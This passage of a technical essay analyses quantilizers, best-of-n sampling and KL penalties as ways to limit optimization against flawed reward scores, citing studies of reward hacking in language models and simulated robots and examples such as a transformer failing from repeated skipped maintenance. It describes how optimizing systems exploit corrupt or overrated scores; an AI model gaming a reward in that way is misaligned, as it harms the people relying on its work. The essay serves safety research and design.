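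They then assumed that only a small share *s* of situations have a corrupt reward, that the agent can reach any situation and stay there, and that high rewards are common, meaning that at most a fraction δ of situations have a true reward below δ on a scale from 0 to 1. Agents that maximize the observed reward can still do almost as badly as possible. Everitt and colleagues' quantilizing agent explores every situation, picks at random among those whose observed reward is at least δ, and stays in the one it picked.

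At least 1 − δ of all situations clear this threshold. The chance of having picked a corrupt one is thus at most s/(1 − δ), and otherwise the true reward is at least δ. The best choice is δ = 1 − √s, which limits the average regret per step to

1 − (1 − √s)²

If 0.1% of situations are corrupt, the same share as harmful plans in the running example, the threshold is about 0.97 and the regret is at most about 0.06. Roughly half of that comes from accepting slightly lower rewards and half from the risk of ending up in a corrupt situation.

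Random choice helps here only because the errors are not spread at random. In the examples that Everitt and colleagues give, the corrupt situations are exactly the ones a maximizer would choose. Everitt and colleagues compare randomizing to the way programmers protect Quicksort, a sorting program that is fast on most lists but very slow on certain ones, by shuffling the list first.

They also ran a small simulation on a grid of 25 tiles, one of which was corrupt and showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. With four good tiles worth 0.9 each, the quantilizing agent averaged a true reward of 0.67 to 0.77, depending on the threshold. Q-learning, a standard method that tries to maximize the observed reward, averaged 0.009. With only one good tile as an alternative to the corrupt one, the quantilizing agent averaged just 0.05 to 0.38. The guarantee applies only to the average, and individual runs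 varied widely because the agent picks one tile and stays there. The standard deviations were 0.32 to 0.39 in the four-tile case.

Adding randomness is not enough when many of the options lead to the same bad outcome. Everitt and colleagues describe a case with one action that leads to a good situation and many that lead to the same corrupt one. Softmax, a common method that favors higher-valued actions but sometimes takes others, almost always ends up in the corrupt situation because so many actions lead there. Everitt and colleagues' agent picks among situations instead of actions, and goes to each of the two half the time. Similarly, if 400 of the 500 top verified plans are slight variations on one that exploits a gap, drawing among the 500 is a poor safeguard, so it matters a lot how γ distributes probability over near-duplicates.

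For tasks in which staying in one place earns nothing, they define a more general agent that samples among whole policies and ensures that the policies earn their reward in different situations. They call it impractical because it must estimate the value of every policy.

### What people have built since

GreaterWrong's *Quantilization*, an index of forum writing on the subject, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design anyone could build. A reply to a reader on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, describes training one as an open problem. Readers of *Explained simply quantilizers* are more optimistic and suggest starting with a trusted language model, sampling many outputs to find the score at the desired percentile, and then drawing new outputs until one exceeds it. One of them expects this to be easy but to perform too poorly to be useful.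 The two views are compatible, since sampling from the top of a trusted model's outputs is much easier than training a network to quantilize by itself.

The sampling version can keep the exact guarantee. It draws N verified plans from γ and picks one at random from the best m. A given plan a appears in the pool N × γ(a) times on average, and each appearance has at most a 1/m chance of being picked, so the plan's probability is at most (N/m) × γ(a). With N = 1,000 and m = 10, the amplification factor is at most 100, the same as for a 0.01-quantilizer, and the cut-off doesn't have to be estimated. Taking the best of N draws is the case m = 1.

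This needs 1,000 proofs for every decision. Designers can attempt fewer by estimating the cut-off once, then scoring each new plan and trying to verify it only if it scores high enough. The order of the two checks does not change the distribution of the plans that pass both. But the estimated cut-off may be wrong. If designers set it at the top 1% of a sample of 1,000 verified plans, the true fraction above it will typically be between 0.7% and 1.3%, and the amplification factor could easily be 140 instead of the intended 100.

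Most work on language models limits optimization in a related but weaker way, usually by penalizing the KL divergence between the trained model and the original one, an average measure of how far two distributions differ. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* shows how this relates to quantilizing. If the penalty is on the largest factor by which any option's probability rises, the best response is a quantilizer. If the penalty is on the KL divergence, the best response multiplies each option's base probability by exp(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales. This doesn't cap how much any one option's probability can rise. If a plan scores 20β above a typical one, its probability relative to the typical plan's rises almost 500 million-fold, so an error that produces one enormous score can overwhelm a very small base probability. *Theoretical Limits of Language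 Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the harm from an inaccurate score grows as this penalty shrinks.

Some methods restore the cap by replacing the score with a rank. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) describes training chat models of seven and eight billion parameters by ranking each answer against answers from the original model. Since ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the rescaling factor can be calculated exactly, and the answer with the highest rank becomes 1/(β(1 − e^(−1/β))) times as likely as under the original model. With β = 0.1 that is almost exactly 10, the same as for a 0.1-quantilizer, but the factor declines gradually below the top instead of dropping to zero at a cut-off. These results hold for the mathematical optimum, which a trained model may not reach.

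*Quark* (2022) comes closer to a quantilizer. It samples text from a model, sorts the samples into quantiles by score, and trains the model to produce text from whichever quantile is requested. The trained model is then prompted for the top quantile. One test was making a language model less toxic. The procedure repeats, however, drawing later samples from the updated model. Quantilizing at 0.1 three times, each time starting from the previous result, can make an option up to 1,000 times as likely as it was under the original model. Quark also uses a KL penalty, which limits drift from the original model on average but not for any particular output.

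### The objection about bits

In a 2021 post indexed on GreaterWrong, itaibn0 argues that a quantilizer is essentially an ordinary optimizer with a limit on how much output it can produce. Selecting from the top fraction *q* takes about log₂(1/*q*) bits of choice, or 3.3 bits at *q* = 0.1 and 10 bits at *q* = 0.001. Picking the best of 5,000 plans takes 12.3 bits.

A quantilizer with *q* = 2⁻ⁿ does about as well as an optimizer whose output is limited to about n bits. If γ generates descriptions by tossing coins, it produces the best plan that can be described in n bits with a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ. The top 2⁻ⁿ of γ therefore contains only plans that score at least as well, so the quantilizer matches the optimizer. Conversely, take a fixed list of plans drawn pseudo-randomly from γ. About one in 2ⁿ of them is in the top 2⁻ⁿ, so a list of a few times 2ⁿ plans almost certainly includes one.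 The optimizer can give that plan's position on the list in n bits plus a few more, so it does as well as the quantilizer. Safety researchers had already considered controlling powerful AI systems by restricting their output and had found this unsatisfactory, so itaibn0 concludes that quantilizers fail as well.

The equivalence depends on γ producing plans more or less at random. Nearly every plan such a γ produces for running a power grid is gibberish, and a working one might turn up once in 2⁵⁰ draws. A useful quantilizer would need a *q* of about 2⁻⁵⁰, and the resulting cap of 2⁵⁰ on amplification is too weak to protect anyone. If γ imitates experienced grid engineers, most of the plans already work, and a *q* of 0.1 can select better plans than a typical engineer's while the cap stays at 10. The quantilizer has log₂(1/q) bits of choice in both cases, but γ determines which plans it chooses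 from.

The equivalence also covers only scores, and two rules with equal scores can differ in harm. An optimizer restricted to ten bits may pick the same harmful plan every time if that plan has a short description. A quantilizer picks it often only if it is reasonably likely under γ. Counting bits therefore bounds harm only when combined with an estimate of how often γ produces harmful plans. If engineers would propose a verified plan with a hidden harm once in a million times, a 0.001-quantilizer over their plans does so at most once in a thousand. If they would do so once in a thousand, the same ten bits of selection can make harm certain.

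## Taking the best of n draws

Best-of-*n* keeps the highest-scoring of *n* draws from the base distribution γ. For now, γ covers only verified plans. Best-of-*n* is the simplest rule that uses the scores, and people who run language models often use it to get better answers without retraining. At *n* = 1 it is random selection, and as *n* grows it approaches maximization.

### How far the rule shifts probabilities

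Let *u* be the share of γ that scores no higher than a given plan, so that a plan with *u* = 0.99 is at the edge of the top 1%. If no single plan has much probability, the rank *u* of one draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of *n* draws has a rank of at most *u* only if all *n* draws do, which happens with probability uⁿ. Differentiating this gives the factor by which best-of-*n* multiplies the probability of a plan at rank *u*:

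n × uⁿ⁻¹

At *n* = 100 the factor is 100 for the very best plan, about 37 for a plan at rank 0.99, 0.6 at rank 0.95, and almost zero for the median plan. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact formula for plans that each have noticeable probability. If F is the share of γ that scores no higher than a given plan and G is the share that scores strictly lower, best-of-*n* picks that plan with probability Fⁿ − Gⁿ.

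The amplification factor is therefore *n*. The earlier argument about pools of draws gives the same factor without assuming anything about ranks or ties. As with a quantilizer, the average of any hidden cost that is never negative is at most *n* times its average for a single draw.

In the worst case of the running example, the system picks a harmful plan whenever it draws at least one of the five. The probability of this is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or 1% at *n* = 10, 9.5% at *n* = 100 and 63% at *n* = 1,000. If hidden harm instead raises scores by one, two or three standard deviations, the probability at *n* = 100 is about 0.8%, 3.2% or 6.5%, respectively. These figures are for a single decision, and the risk accumulates over many.

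### Two measures that disagree

A *q*-quantilizer has an average rank of 1 − q/2, and best-of-*n* has an average rank of n/(n + 1). The two are equal when q = 2/(n + 1), which gives the quantilizer an amplification factor of (n + 1)/2, about half that of best-of-*n*. The table compares best-of-100 with two quantilizers, one with the same average rank and one with the same amplification factor. Scores follow a bell curve and are in standard deviations above the mean.

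| Rule | Amplification factor | KL divergence from γ | Average score | Worst-case harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-100 | 100 | 3.6 nats | 2.51 | 9.5% |
| Quantilizer with the same average rank, *q* = 0.0198 | 50.5 | 3.9 nats | 2.42 | 5.1% |
| Quantilizer with the same factor, *q* = 0.01 | 100 | 4.6 nats | 2.67 | 10% |

Best-of-100 allows about twice the worst-case amplification of the quantilizer with the same average rank, but its KL divergence from γ is smaller. The quantilizer's divergence is log(1/q), and the usual formula for best-of-*n* is log n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami and colleagues show that the best-of-*n* formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. With two equally likely options, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats (the unit of divergence when the logarithm is natural), while the formula grows without limit as *n* increases. The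 formula is nearly exact when repeated draws of the same option are unlikely.

The measures disagree because KL divergence averages the logarithm of the factor over the plans that the rule picks, while the amplification factor is the largest single value. Best-of-100 multiplies the top plan's probability by 100, but only about half of its picks have a factor above 50.5, and about 13.5% fall below the quantilizer's cut-off. The picks with lower factors reduce the average, and the logarithm shrinks the difference between 50 and 100 to 0.7 nats.

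For hidden harm, the relevant measure is the amplification factor, because the harm may be entirely in the few plans that the rule favors most. A limit on KL divergence alone is much weaker. A rule could pick the five harmful plans 62% of the time and still be within 3.6 nats of γ. Raising the probability of a disaster from one in a million to one in a hundred takes only 0.08 nats, less than the 0.19 nats of best-of-2. More generally, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if extreme scores are common enough under the base distribution, some other distribution has an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base.

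Wahi (2026) shows in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a larger divergence does not necessarily mean more exploitation. In the paper's example, there are three equally likely outputs, one of which the score overrates. One rule moves a lot of probability onto an output that the score judges correctly, giving a divergence of 0.28 nats. Another moves a little onto the overrated output, giving a divergence of 0.013 nats, but has the larger gap between score and true value. Wahi also shows that this gap can widen by at most M × √(d/2), where *d* is the divergence and M is the width of the range of scoring errors. For best-of-*n*, this limit exceeds M from *n* = 20 onwards and so adds no constraint.

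KL divergence is still useful because, as Beirami and colleagues note, a small value indicates that a language model has largely kept its general abilities.

### Verifying before or after selecting

Proofs cost money, so a designer may want to draw *n* unverified plans, try to verify only the one with the top score, and start again with a fresh batch if the proof fails. This can be far more dangerous than verifying first. Plans that skip precautions tend to score well but fail verification, so in most batches they beat the harmless plans that would pass.

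Suppose that, of the original 10,000 plans, the five with hidden harm score highest, the 5,000 rejected plans come next, and the 4,995 harmless verified plans come last. With *n* = 10, the winner of a batch passes the verifier only if the batch contains at least one of the five harmful plans (a probability of 0.5%) or consists entirely of harmless verified plans (0.1%). About 84% of the winners that pass are therefore harmful. If the system verifies first and then takes the best of ten verified plans, 1% of the winners are harmful.

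The system can avoid this problem by drawing *n* unverified plans, sorting them by score and trying to verify them from the top down. It acts on the first one that passes and does nothing if none does. This gives the same result as verifying the whole batch, usually with fewer proofs. As with the cap on random draws, the probability that a run ends in harm is at most n × P(harm and pass), which is 0.5% here.

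Verifying plans first doesn't remove the unsafe ones that the verifier wrongly accepts, and increasing *n* produces more of them. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, measured this in simulated robots. At each step, a model proposed up to 75 short movements, and a physics simulator with deliberate errors predicted whether each one would break a safety rule and how much progress it would make. In one analysis, the researchers discarded every movement the simulator predicted to be unsafe and took the best of the rest. The number of decisions in which the chosen movement actually broke a rule rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75.

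That is a 1.7-fold rise for 15 times as many candidates, far less than the worst case. Part of the rise may come from how the researchers counted. They left out decisions in which no candidate looked safe, and there were 268 of those at *n* = 5 and none at *n* = 75.

The main experiments scored movements on a mix of predicted safety and progress, without the filter. Averaged over all 60 task settings and three kinds of error, more candidates helped a little. Robots finished the task safely 43.8% of the time with one candidate and 47.0% with 75, and the share of runs that broke a rule fell from 10.3% to 9.1%. With an accurate simulator it fell to 4.5%, so the errors removed most of the possible gain in safety. Results on some tasks got much worse. When the robot had to put down a banana, violations rose from 40% with five candidates to 80% with 50, but each figure comes from only ten runs,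 and Khattar and colleagues picked such examples after seeing the results.

### How the size of scoring errors matters

Kwa and colleagues also tested best-of-*n* on artificial numbers, where each score was the sum of a true value and an independent error. They ran 100 trials for each value of *n* tested, from 1 to 65,536. The true value had a standard deviation of 2. In most cases the error had a standard deviation of 1, which gave a correlation of about 0.9 between score and true value.

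When errors followed a bell curve, the winner's true value kept rising with *n*. The other error distributions were heavy-tailed, meaning extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. In five of the six combinations with moderately heavy tails, the winner's true value peaked at an *n* of roughly 100 to 1,000 and then declined. In the sixth, it peaked only near the top of the range. Under the Lévy distribution, which had the heaviest tail, best-of-*n* never did noticeably better than a random draw.

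A very high score needs a large true value, a large error, or both. If errors have a much heavier tail than true values, it is by far most likely to come from one enormous error, and the winner's true value is then about average. Kwa and colleagues prove this for a rule that accepts only scores above a threshold, as the threshold rises. They also prove that if errors are sufficiently light-tailed and true values have no upper limit, the average true value of accepted options grows without limit.

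Under these assumptions, the worst result of too much selection is an average plan. Hidden harm can make the result worse than average because it is not independent of the score. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which even a mild dependence between error and true value removes the benefit of selection. True values follow a bell curve, and the errors average zero for every true value, but only options with middling true values have any error. The highest scores then all belong to middling options. When they examined two scoring models for language, the scores looked light-tailed, yet earlier experiments had found that too much optimization lowers quality. They think dependence between error and true value explains the drop in quality.

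Wahi's model, which is small enough to calculate exactly, shows average true value rising and then falling as *n* grows. It has five outputs, with base probabilities of 50%, 30%, 16%, 3.5% and 0.5%, and true values of 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. A flawed score ranks the two rarest outputs highest. A single random draw has an average true value of 0.31. Best-of-*n* reaches its maximum of 0.68 at *n* = 8, falls below the random draw at *n* = 87, and approaches 0.1 as it selects the rarest output almost every time. With a second score, which overrates the most common output instead, the average falls immediately, to 0.18 at *n* = 2. An amplification factor of 2 offers little protection when γ already produces that output half the time.

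*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that in the worst case best-of-*n* loses at least about 0.17 × √n × ε compared with the best possible choice, where ε is the typical size of the scoring error under the base distribution. The √n is consistent with the amplification factor, because squared error is never negative, so best-of-*n* can multiply its average by at most *n* and the typical error by at most √n.

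### Choosing n

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes HedgeTune, a method for finding the best *n*, if there is one. It needs a sample of options whose scores and true values are both known. HedgeTune turns the scores into ranks, reweights the sample by the best-of-*n* formula, and solves for the *n* at which a further increase stops raising the average true value. The same sample works for every *n*, so designers don't have to run the system at each setting.

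The method relies on a theorem that the average true value has at most one peak or trough as *n* changes. Khalaf and colleagues state it for any bounded true value that is never negative, but it doesn't hold that generally. Suppose that plans fall into four tiers by score, from lowest to highest, with base probabilities of 90%, 9%, 0.9% and 0.1%. Plans in the second and fourth tiers are worth 1 and the others nothing. The average true value is then 0.09 at *n* = 1, 0.72 at *n* = 20, 0.32 at *n* = 200 and 0.86 at *n* = 2,000. The theorem does hold if true value rises and then falls only once as the score increases, which is a reasonable assumption for many scores.

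Hidden harm is a bigger obstacle, because people cannot include harm they do not recognize in the sample of true values. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue more broadly in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate in advance the point at which optimization turns harmful, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a limit set on principle. Their argument concerns training such systems, for which no one has a mathematical description of the gap between the objective and what people want. Tuning can work for visible faults such as wrong answers, but their objection applies fully to harms that no one has thought to measure.

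Without such a sample, a designer can assume the worst case, as for a quantilizer, and subtract *n* × *k* from the average score, where *k* is the average hidden damage under γ. With *k* = 0.01 standard deviations, as before, the guarantee peaks at about 1.76 near *n* = 40, compared with 1.94 for the best quantilizer.

The *n* at which measured quality peaks varies a great deal. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment in which quality declined above *n* = 16 when a quarter of the human comparisons behind the score were wrong, which is about how often real raters disagree. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used a scoring model to choose among a small language model's answers to school mathematics questions. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and was down to 71.5% at *n* = 512. On a harder set of reasoning problems, it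 fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. The best *n* for one kind of task may be a poor choice for another.

### Softening the choice

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes a rule that picks among the *n* draws with probability proportional to exp(score/λ), instead of always taking the top one. A very low temperature λ gives ordinary best-of-*n*, and a very high one gives a random draw. As *n* grows, the distribution of the selected draw approaches the one with the highest average score for a given KL divergence from γ, and the divergence between the two shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

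Softening lowers the amplification factor if the scores are bounded. For scores between 0 and 1, the paper's formula implies that the factor is at most *n* × e^(1/λ) / (e^(1/λ) + *n* − 1). With *n* = 100 and λ = 0.5, that is about 7 instead of 100. If scores have no upper limit, one very large score can outweigh all the others and bring the factor back to nearly 100. Softening therefore works poorly against heavy-tailed errors unless the designer caps the scores or replaces them with ranks.

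Khalaf and colleagues propose best-of-Poisson, which randomizes the number of draws instead. The system makes one draw plus a Poisson-distributed number of extra draws with mean μ, then takes the best. The amplification factor is μ + 1, which is also the average number of draws. Its advantage over best-of-*n* is that it comes within 0.007 nats of the KL-optimal distribution when the scores are ranks, with only one setting to tune. It protects no better against rare harm than best-of-*n* with the same average number of draws.

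Softening produced modest gains in experiments. Khalaf and colleagues made the score misleading for the top 5% of 60,000 answers, and a well-chosen temperature raised the average true value by about 10% over ordinary best-of-*n* once *n* reached about 50. In Khattar and colleagues' robot experiments with 75 candidates, softening cut violations from 7.8% to 5.2% when the simulated arm responded too weakly to commands, and from 9.5% to 7.2% when it responded too strongly. The gain was smaller when the simulator misjudged where objects were, and no single temperature was best for all three errors.

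They also tried fitting new weights for safety and progress. With the misjudged positions, the procedure gave safety a weight of zero, and violations rose from 8.5% to 9.2%. The procedure had maximized an average of true safety and true progress, so a gain in one could make up for a loss in the other.

Yu and colleagues lower the scores of unusual answers instead. They train a small network on ordinary answers to predict the scoring model's internal representation of each one. The network's prediction error is larger on unfamiliar answers, and the method subtracts this error from the score. At *n* = 512 on the school mathematics questions, accuracy was 81.1%, compared with 71.5% for the score alone. On the harder reasoning problems it was 11.0%, compared with 1.7%. Ignoring the score and choosing the most typical answer did better on those problems, at 22.1%, which suggests that using the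 score lowered accuracy there. The penalty can help with hidden harm only if harmful plans differ from the network's training data. A plan that leaves out a precaution may look ordinary, particularly if many of the training plans leave it out too.

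## Repeated draws and long sequences of decisions

Each limit described so far covers one decision. A system that runs a power grid makes thousands, and people often ask it for another plan when they dislike the first. Both the number of decisions and the repeated requests can turn a small risk into a large one.

### Many separate decisions

If each decision causes harm with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one harm in N decisions is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For a 0.1-quantilizer on the 5,000 verified plans, p is 1% in the worst case, so the chance of at least one harm in 100 decisions is 63%. Random selection, at 0.1% per decision, reaches the same chance after about 1,000 decisions.

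The total risk is never more than N × p, so a designer can work backwards from an acceptable total R. If random selection causes harm with probability p₀, a quantilizer stays within R as long as N × p₀/q ≤ R. For 100 decisions with p₀ = 0.1% and R = 10%, this condition requires q = 1, which is the same as random selection. If p₀ is one in a million and R is 1%, it allows an amplification factor (1/q) of 100 on each of the 100 decisions.

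Jessica Taylor showed that repetition does not weaken the quantilizer's guarantee if the costs of separate decisions add up. Each decision's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of a draw from γ, so the expected total is at most 1/q times the expected total for the same number of draws from γ.

Correlation changes how harms cluster, but not the expected number of them. Suppose 100 power stations each run a plan that has a 1% chance of shutting the station down, and the grid can survive up to five shutdowns at once. If each station draws its own plan, more than five shut down about 0.05% of the time. If all of them run the same drawn plan, all 100 shut down together 1% of the time, so the risk of a blackout is nearly 20 times as high. However, with separate draws, at least one station will probably shut down. Separate draws are therefore better when society can absorb a few failures, but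 worse when a single failure is a catastrophe.

### Quantilizing one step at a time

The guarantee weakens much faster when several steps together cause a harm that none of them causes alone. Suppose a system decides each day whether to skip maintenance on a transformer, which fails if crews skip 20 days in a row. The specification covers only one day at a time, so every daily schedule passes the verifier. γ comes from experienced engineers, who skip at random half the time and so skip 20 days in a row about once in a million 20-day periods.

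Skipping saves money, so it scores higher. A 0.5-quantilizer that is rerun every day draws from the top half of that day's options, all of which are to skip. The transformer is therefore certain to fail, even though the quantilizer never makes any day's choice more than twice as likely as the engineers do.

In general, the probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the steps before it. A quantilizer multiplies each of those by at most 1/q, so over T steps

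Q(a₁, …, a_T) ≤ γ(a₁, …, a_T) × (1/q)ᵀ

With *q* = 0.5 and 20 steps, the factor is 2²⁰, or about one million. Quantilizing once over complete 20-day sequences keeps the factor at 1/*q*, which is 2 here. The table compares the two approaches.

| Rule | Largest factor for a 20-day sequence | Average days skipped | Chance of skipping all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers' habits (γ) | 1 | 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
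| Quantilizing each day, *q* = 0.5 | 1,000,000 | 20 | certain |
| Quantilizing each day, *q* = 0.891 | 10 | 11.2 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Quantilizing the whole sequence, *q* = 0.5 | 2 | 11.8 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Quantilizing the whole sequence, *q* = 0.1 | 10 | 13.9 | 1 in 100,000 |

At the same limit of 10, quantilizing the whole sequence saves considerably more money than quantilizing each day.

Even so, MIRI's summary of Taylor's paper reports that ordinary quantilizers "behave poorly in repeated games", and the example shows why. Quantilizing each step separately removes the limit on the sequence, while quantilizing the whole sequence keeps the limit but gains less per step as the sequence grows. Over 20 days, the top tenth of sequences has 39% more skipped days than the engineers' average. Over 2,000 days it has only about 4% more, because good and bad days average out in long sequences.

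### Quantilizing whole policies

Real systems react to events, so a quantilizer should usually choose among policies, each of which specifies what to do in every situation that may arise. Carey notes that the quantilizer theorems apply to tasks with many steps only if an "action" means an entire policy.

Ten options a day for 20 days make 10²⁰ possible sequences, and there are even more policies if the system's choices can depend on what happens along the way. As with single plans, the system can sample policies instead of listing them all, but it has to simulate each one it draws. This requires a simulator that can predict 20 days ahead, and a *q* of one in a million would take more than a million simulations for each choice.

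The other difficulty is that the agent has to commit in advance. In Taylor's example for repeated games, an agent chooses two numbers between 0 and 1 and scores their sum. γ draws both numbers uniformly. If a quantilizer with *q* = 1/8 treats each number separately, both are above 0.875, which happens one time in 64 under γ. If it treats the pair as one choice, it draws from the pairs that add up to at least 1.5, which happens one time in eight under γ. Its average total is then 1.67, compared with 1.88 when it treats the numbers separately.

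Suppose the agent makes the second choice after seeing the first. If the first number is 1, the pair rule allows any second number from 0.5 up. An agent that applied a new 1/8-quantilizer at this point would draw from above 0.875 instead. This raises the expected score, but it also raises the largest possible factor for the pair from 8 to 32. To keep the original limit, the agent has to keep following the pair rule, even though it no longer looks like the best quantilizer for the remaining decision.

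Other criteria that judge a sequence as a whole have the same problem. *Quantile Reinforcement Learning* (2016) is about agents that maximize a quantile of their final outcomes, such as the median. The rest of an optimal plan may no longer be optimal once the agent is partway through it, but replanning at every step can lead to worse results than an available alternative.

### Kosoy's quantilal policies

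In 2018 Vanessa Kosoy proposed an intermediate approach for tasks that can be modeled as a finite Markov decision process. Such a process has finitely many states and actions, and the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action. Each state has a reward, and later rewards count for less. Kosoy assumed that hidden harm can be represented by an unknown, nonnegative penalty in each state, and that penalties are discounted and added up in the same way as rewards. The designers supply a reference policy σ, such as a model of the engineers' behavior, and assume that its expected total penalty is at most 1 in some unit. A number η converts that unit into reward.

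The agent then looks for the policy with the best guaranteed result against the worst possible penalties. Let Zπ(s) be the share of time that policy π spends in state s, with later steps counting for less. The guaranteed result is

expected reward of π − η × max over s of Zπ(s) / Zσ(s)

The ratio is an amplification factor for states, and in the worst case the whole penalty is on the state with the largest ratio. For a single decision, the formula reduces to the quantilizer's expected score minus k/q. Kosoy called the best policy "quantilal". Under standard discounting, some quantilal policy depends only on the current state, but it may need to choose actions at random, whereas ordinary maximization never requires randomness.

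In the maintenance example, the state can be the number of days since the last maintenance. A policy could skip four days, do the maintenance on the fifth, and repeat, which spends a fifth of its time in each of five states. The engineers reach four days without maintenance only 1/32 of the time, so the largest ratio of the policy's share of time in a state to the engineers' share is 6.4. This policy skips 80% of days but never more than four in a row, far fewer than 20. Quantilizing each day with *q* = 0.891 skips only 56% of days.

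However, the engineers would follow this rigid schedule for a full 20 days only once in a million times. It is therefore extreme under the limit on sequences, though mild under the limit on states. The mild rating is correct if harm depends only on how long the transformer has gone without maintenance. But if a thief could learn that the crew comes every fifth day, harm depends on the pattern of visits, which no single state records. The state could be expanded to include the whole history, but then the ratio would rise to a million again.

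Taylor had already described an extreme case. A trading system buys or sells one share every minute, and under γ each is equally likely. Unknown to the system's designers, another computer records each trade as a 0 or a 1 and, after a million trades, runs the result as a program. If the trades encoded a dangerous program, the system would cause a catastrophe, even though it never made any single trade more than twice as likely as under γ. Taylor did not expect independent quantilizers to do this and suspected that they are usually safe. The example is a reason not to assume that costs add up across decisions, but Taylor left open whether a weaker assumption could permit independent quantilizing and still rule out such cases.

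*Computing an exact quantilal policy*, Kosoy's follow-up, gives a way to find the best policy with a linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve efficiently. The unknowns are φ(s, a), the discounted share of time that the agent spends in state s taking action a, and the guaranteed value V. The program maximizes V under these constraints:

- The shares are non-negative and add up to 1.
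- They are consistent with the model, so the time spent in each state matches the starting probabilities and the flow from other states.
- The agent spends no time in any state that the reference policy never visits.
- For every other state s, V is at most the expected reward minus η/Zσ(s) times the share of time spent in s.

The policy then takes action a in state s with probability φ(s, a) divided by the total share for s. The computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than maximizing in this setting. A model with 1,000 states and 10 actions has 10,001 unknowns, which is easy to solve. But a grid with 50 on-off switches has about 10¹⁵ states, which is too many to list. The designers also need to know the transition probabilities in advance.

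### Limiting state visits in practice

Learning systems can approximate such a limit by penalizing how much the agent's state visits differ from those of a trusted policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) compared this with the more common penalty on individual actions in five environments, and penalizing state visits consistently worked better. In one environment, where the agent had to control a simulated patient's blood glucose, policies that chose similar actions produced very different glucose levels because small differences at each step pushed the patient into different states.

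The paper also found that penalizing the χ² divergence often worked better than penalizing the KL divergence. This fits the earlier comparison of measures, because the χ² divergence is the average amplification factor minus one and so gives more weight to very large factors than the KL divergence does.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports less encouraging results. In each of several small grid worlds, it compared a safe policy, a policy that exploited a flawed reward, and a policy trained on the true reward. In many cases, no penalty weight ranked the policy trained on the true reward above the other two.

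A made-up example shows how that can happen. Suppose the exploit scores 10 points more than the safe policy at a divergence of 2, and the real improvement scores 4 points more at a divergence of 1.5. The improvement beats the safe policy only if the weight is below about 2.7, and it beats the exploit only if the weight is above 12, so no weight makes it the best of the three. A strict cap has a similar weakness, because a cap loose enough to allow the improvement may also allow an exploit that stays closer to the safe policy.

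### Asking for another plan

People can also weaken a limit without changing any setting, by drawing again when they dislike a plan. As in best-of-*n*, allowing k draws can make a plan up to k times as likely to be chosen as with a single draw. With a 0.1-quantilizer, ten draws raise the limit on amplification from 10 to 100.

If people keep drawing until they are satisfied, they multiply the probability of any plan by at most one divided by the share of plans they accept, as with a verifier. A reviewer who rejects a fifth of the plans because they look dangerous raises the probability of any other plan by at most a quarter, a small increase in exchange for an extra check. An operator who holds out for one of the 50 cheapest of the 5,000 verified plans turns random selection into a 0.01-quantilizer. In the worst case, that raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to 10%, even though the software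 still labels the selection as random.

It is worse to act on a plan, find the result disappointing, and try another. People cannot undo the plans they have carried out, so the harms from all the attempts add up. The records therefore need to cover every draw, including automatic retries after a task fails.

### Sharing out a total limit

A designer can limit the whole deployment by requiring that no sequence of decisions become more than K times as likely as under γ. A decision with fraction *q* can multiply the likelihood by up to 1/q. These factors multiply across decisions, so their logarithms add, and each decision uses log(1/q) of a total budget of log K. The value of *q* may vary with events, as long as the sum stays within the budget on every possible path. A quantilizer that draws k times for one decision uses log(k/q).

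If all the decisions matter equally and their scores follow a bell curve, it is best to split the selection budget equally, because each extra bit of selection on the same decision gains less than the one before. If a few decisions matter far more, they should get most of the budget. Once the budget runs out, the system can still draw from γ without selecting.

Splitting a budget of K = 10 equally across 1,000 decisions gives *q* = 0.998, so each decision discards only the worst 0.2% of options. Adam Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) similarly argues that, for a single decision, quantilizing the output of a generative model adds few bits of optimization and greatly reduces safety, so a developer would probably do better with a larger model trained for longer.

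The system could also ask a person for help. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) examines agents held close to an imitation of a trusted person. This limit can fail if the imitation is merely uncertain about what the person would do in an unfamiliar situation, and such situations are more likely to arise in a long deployment. The paper proposes a pessimistic imitator, which allows only actions the person would clearly be willing to take and leaves the decision to a human when there are none. People may have to keep supervising such a system indefinitely.

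Designers can select much more strongly if they have good reason to think that only a few decisions can combine to cause harm. Suppose the decisions are independent and each possible harm depends on at most *m* of them. The expected harm is then at most (1/*q*)ᵐ times its value under γ, however many decisions there are. With *q* = 0.5, the factor is 2 if harms come from single decisions and 4 if they come from pairs, but about a million if it takes 20 skipped days to break a transformer. Designers can't determine *m* from the verified plans, because it depends on the harms that the specification left out.

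## Choosing the base distribution

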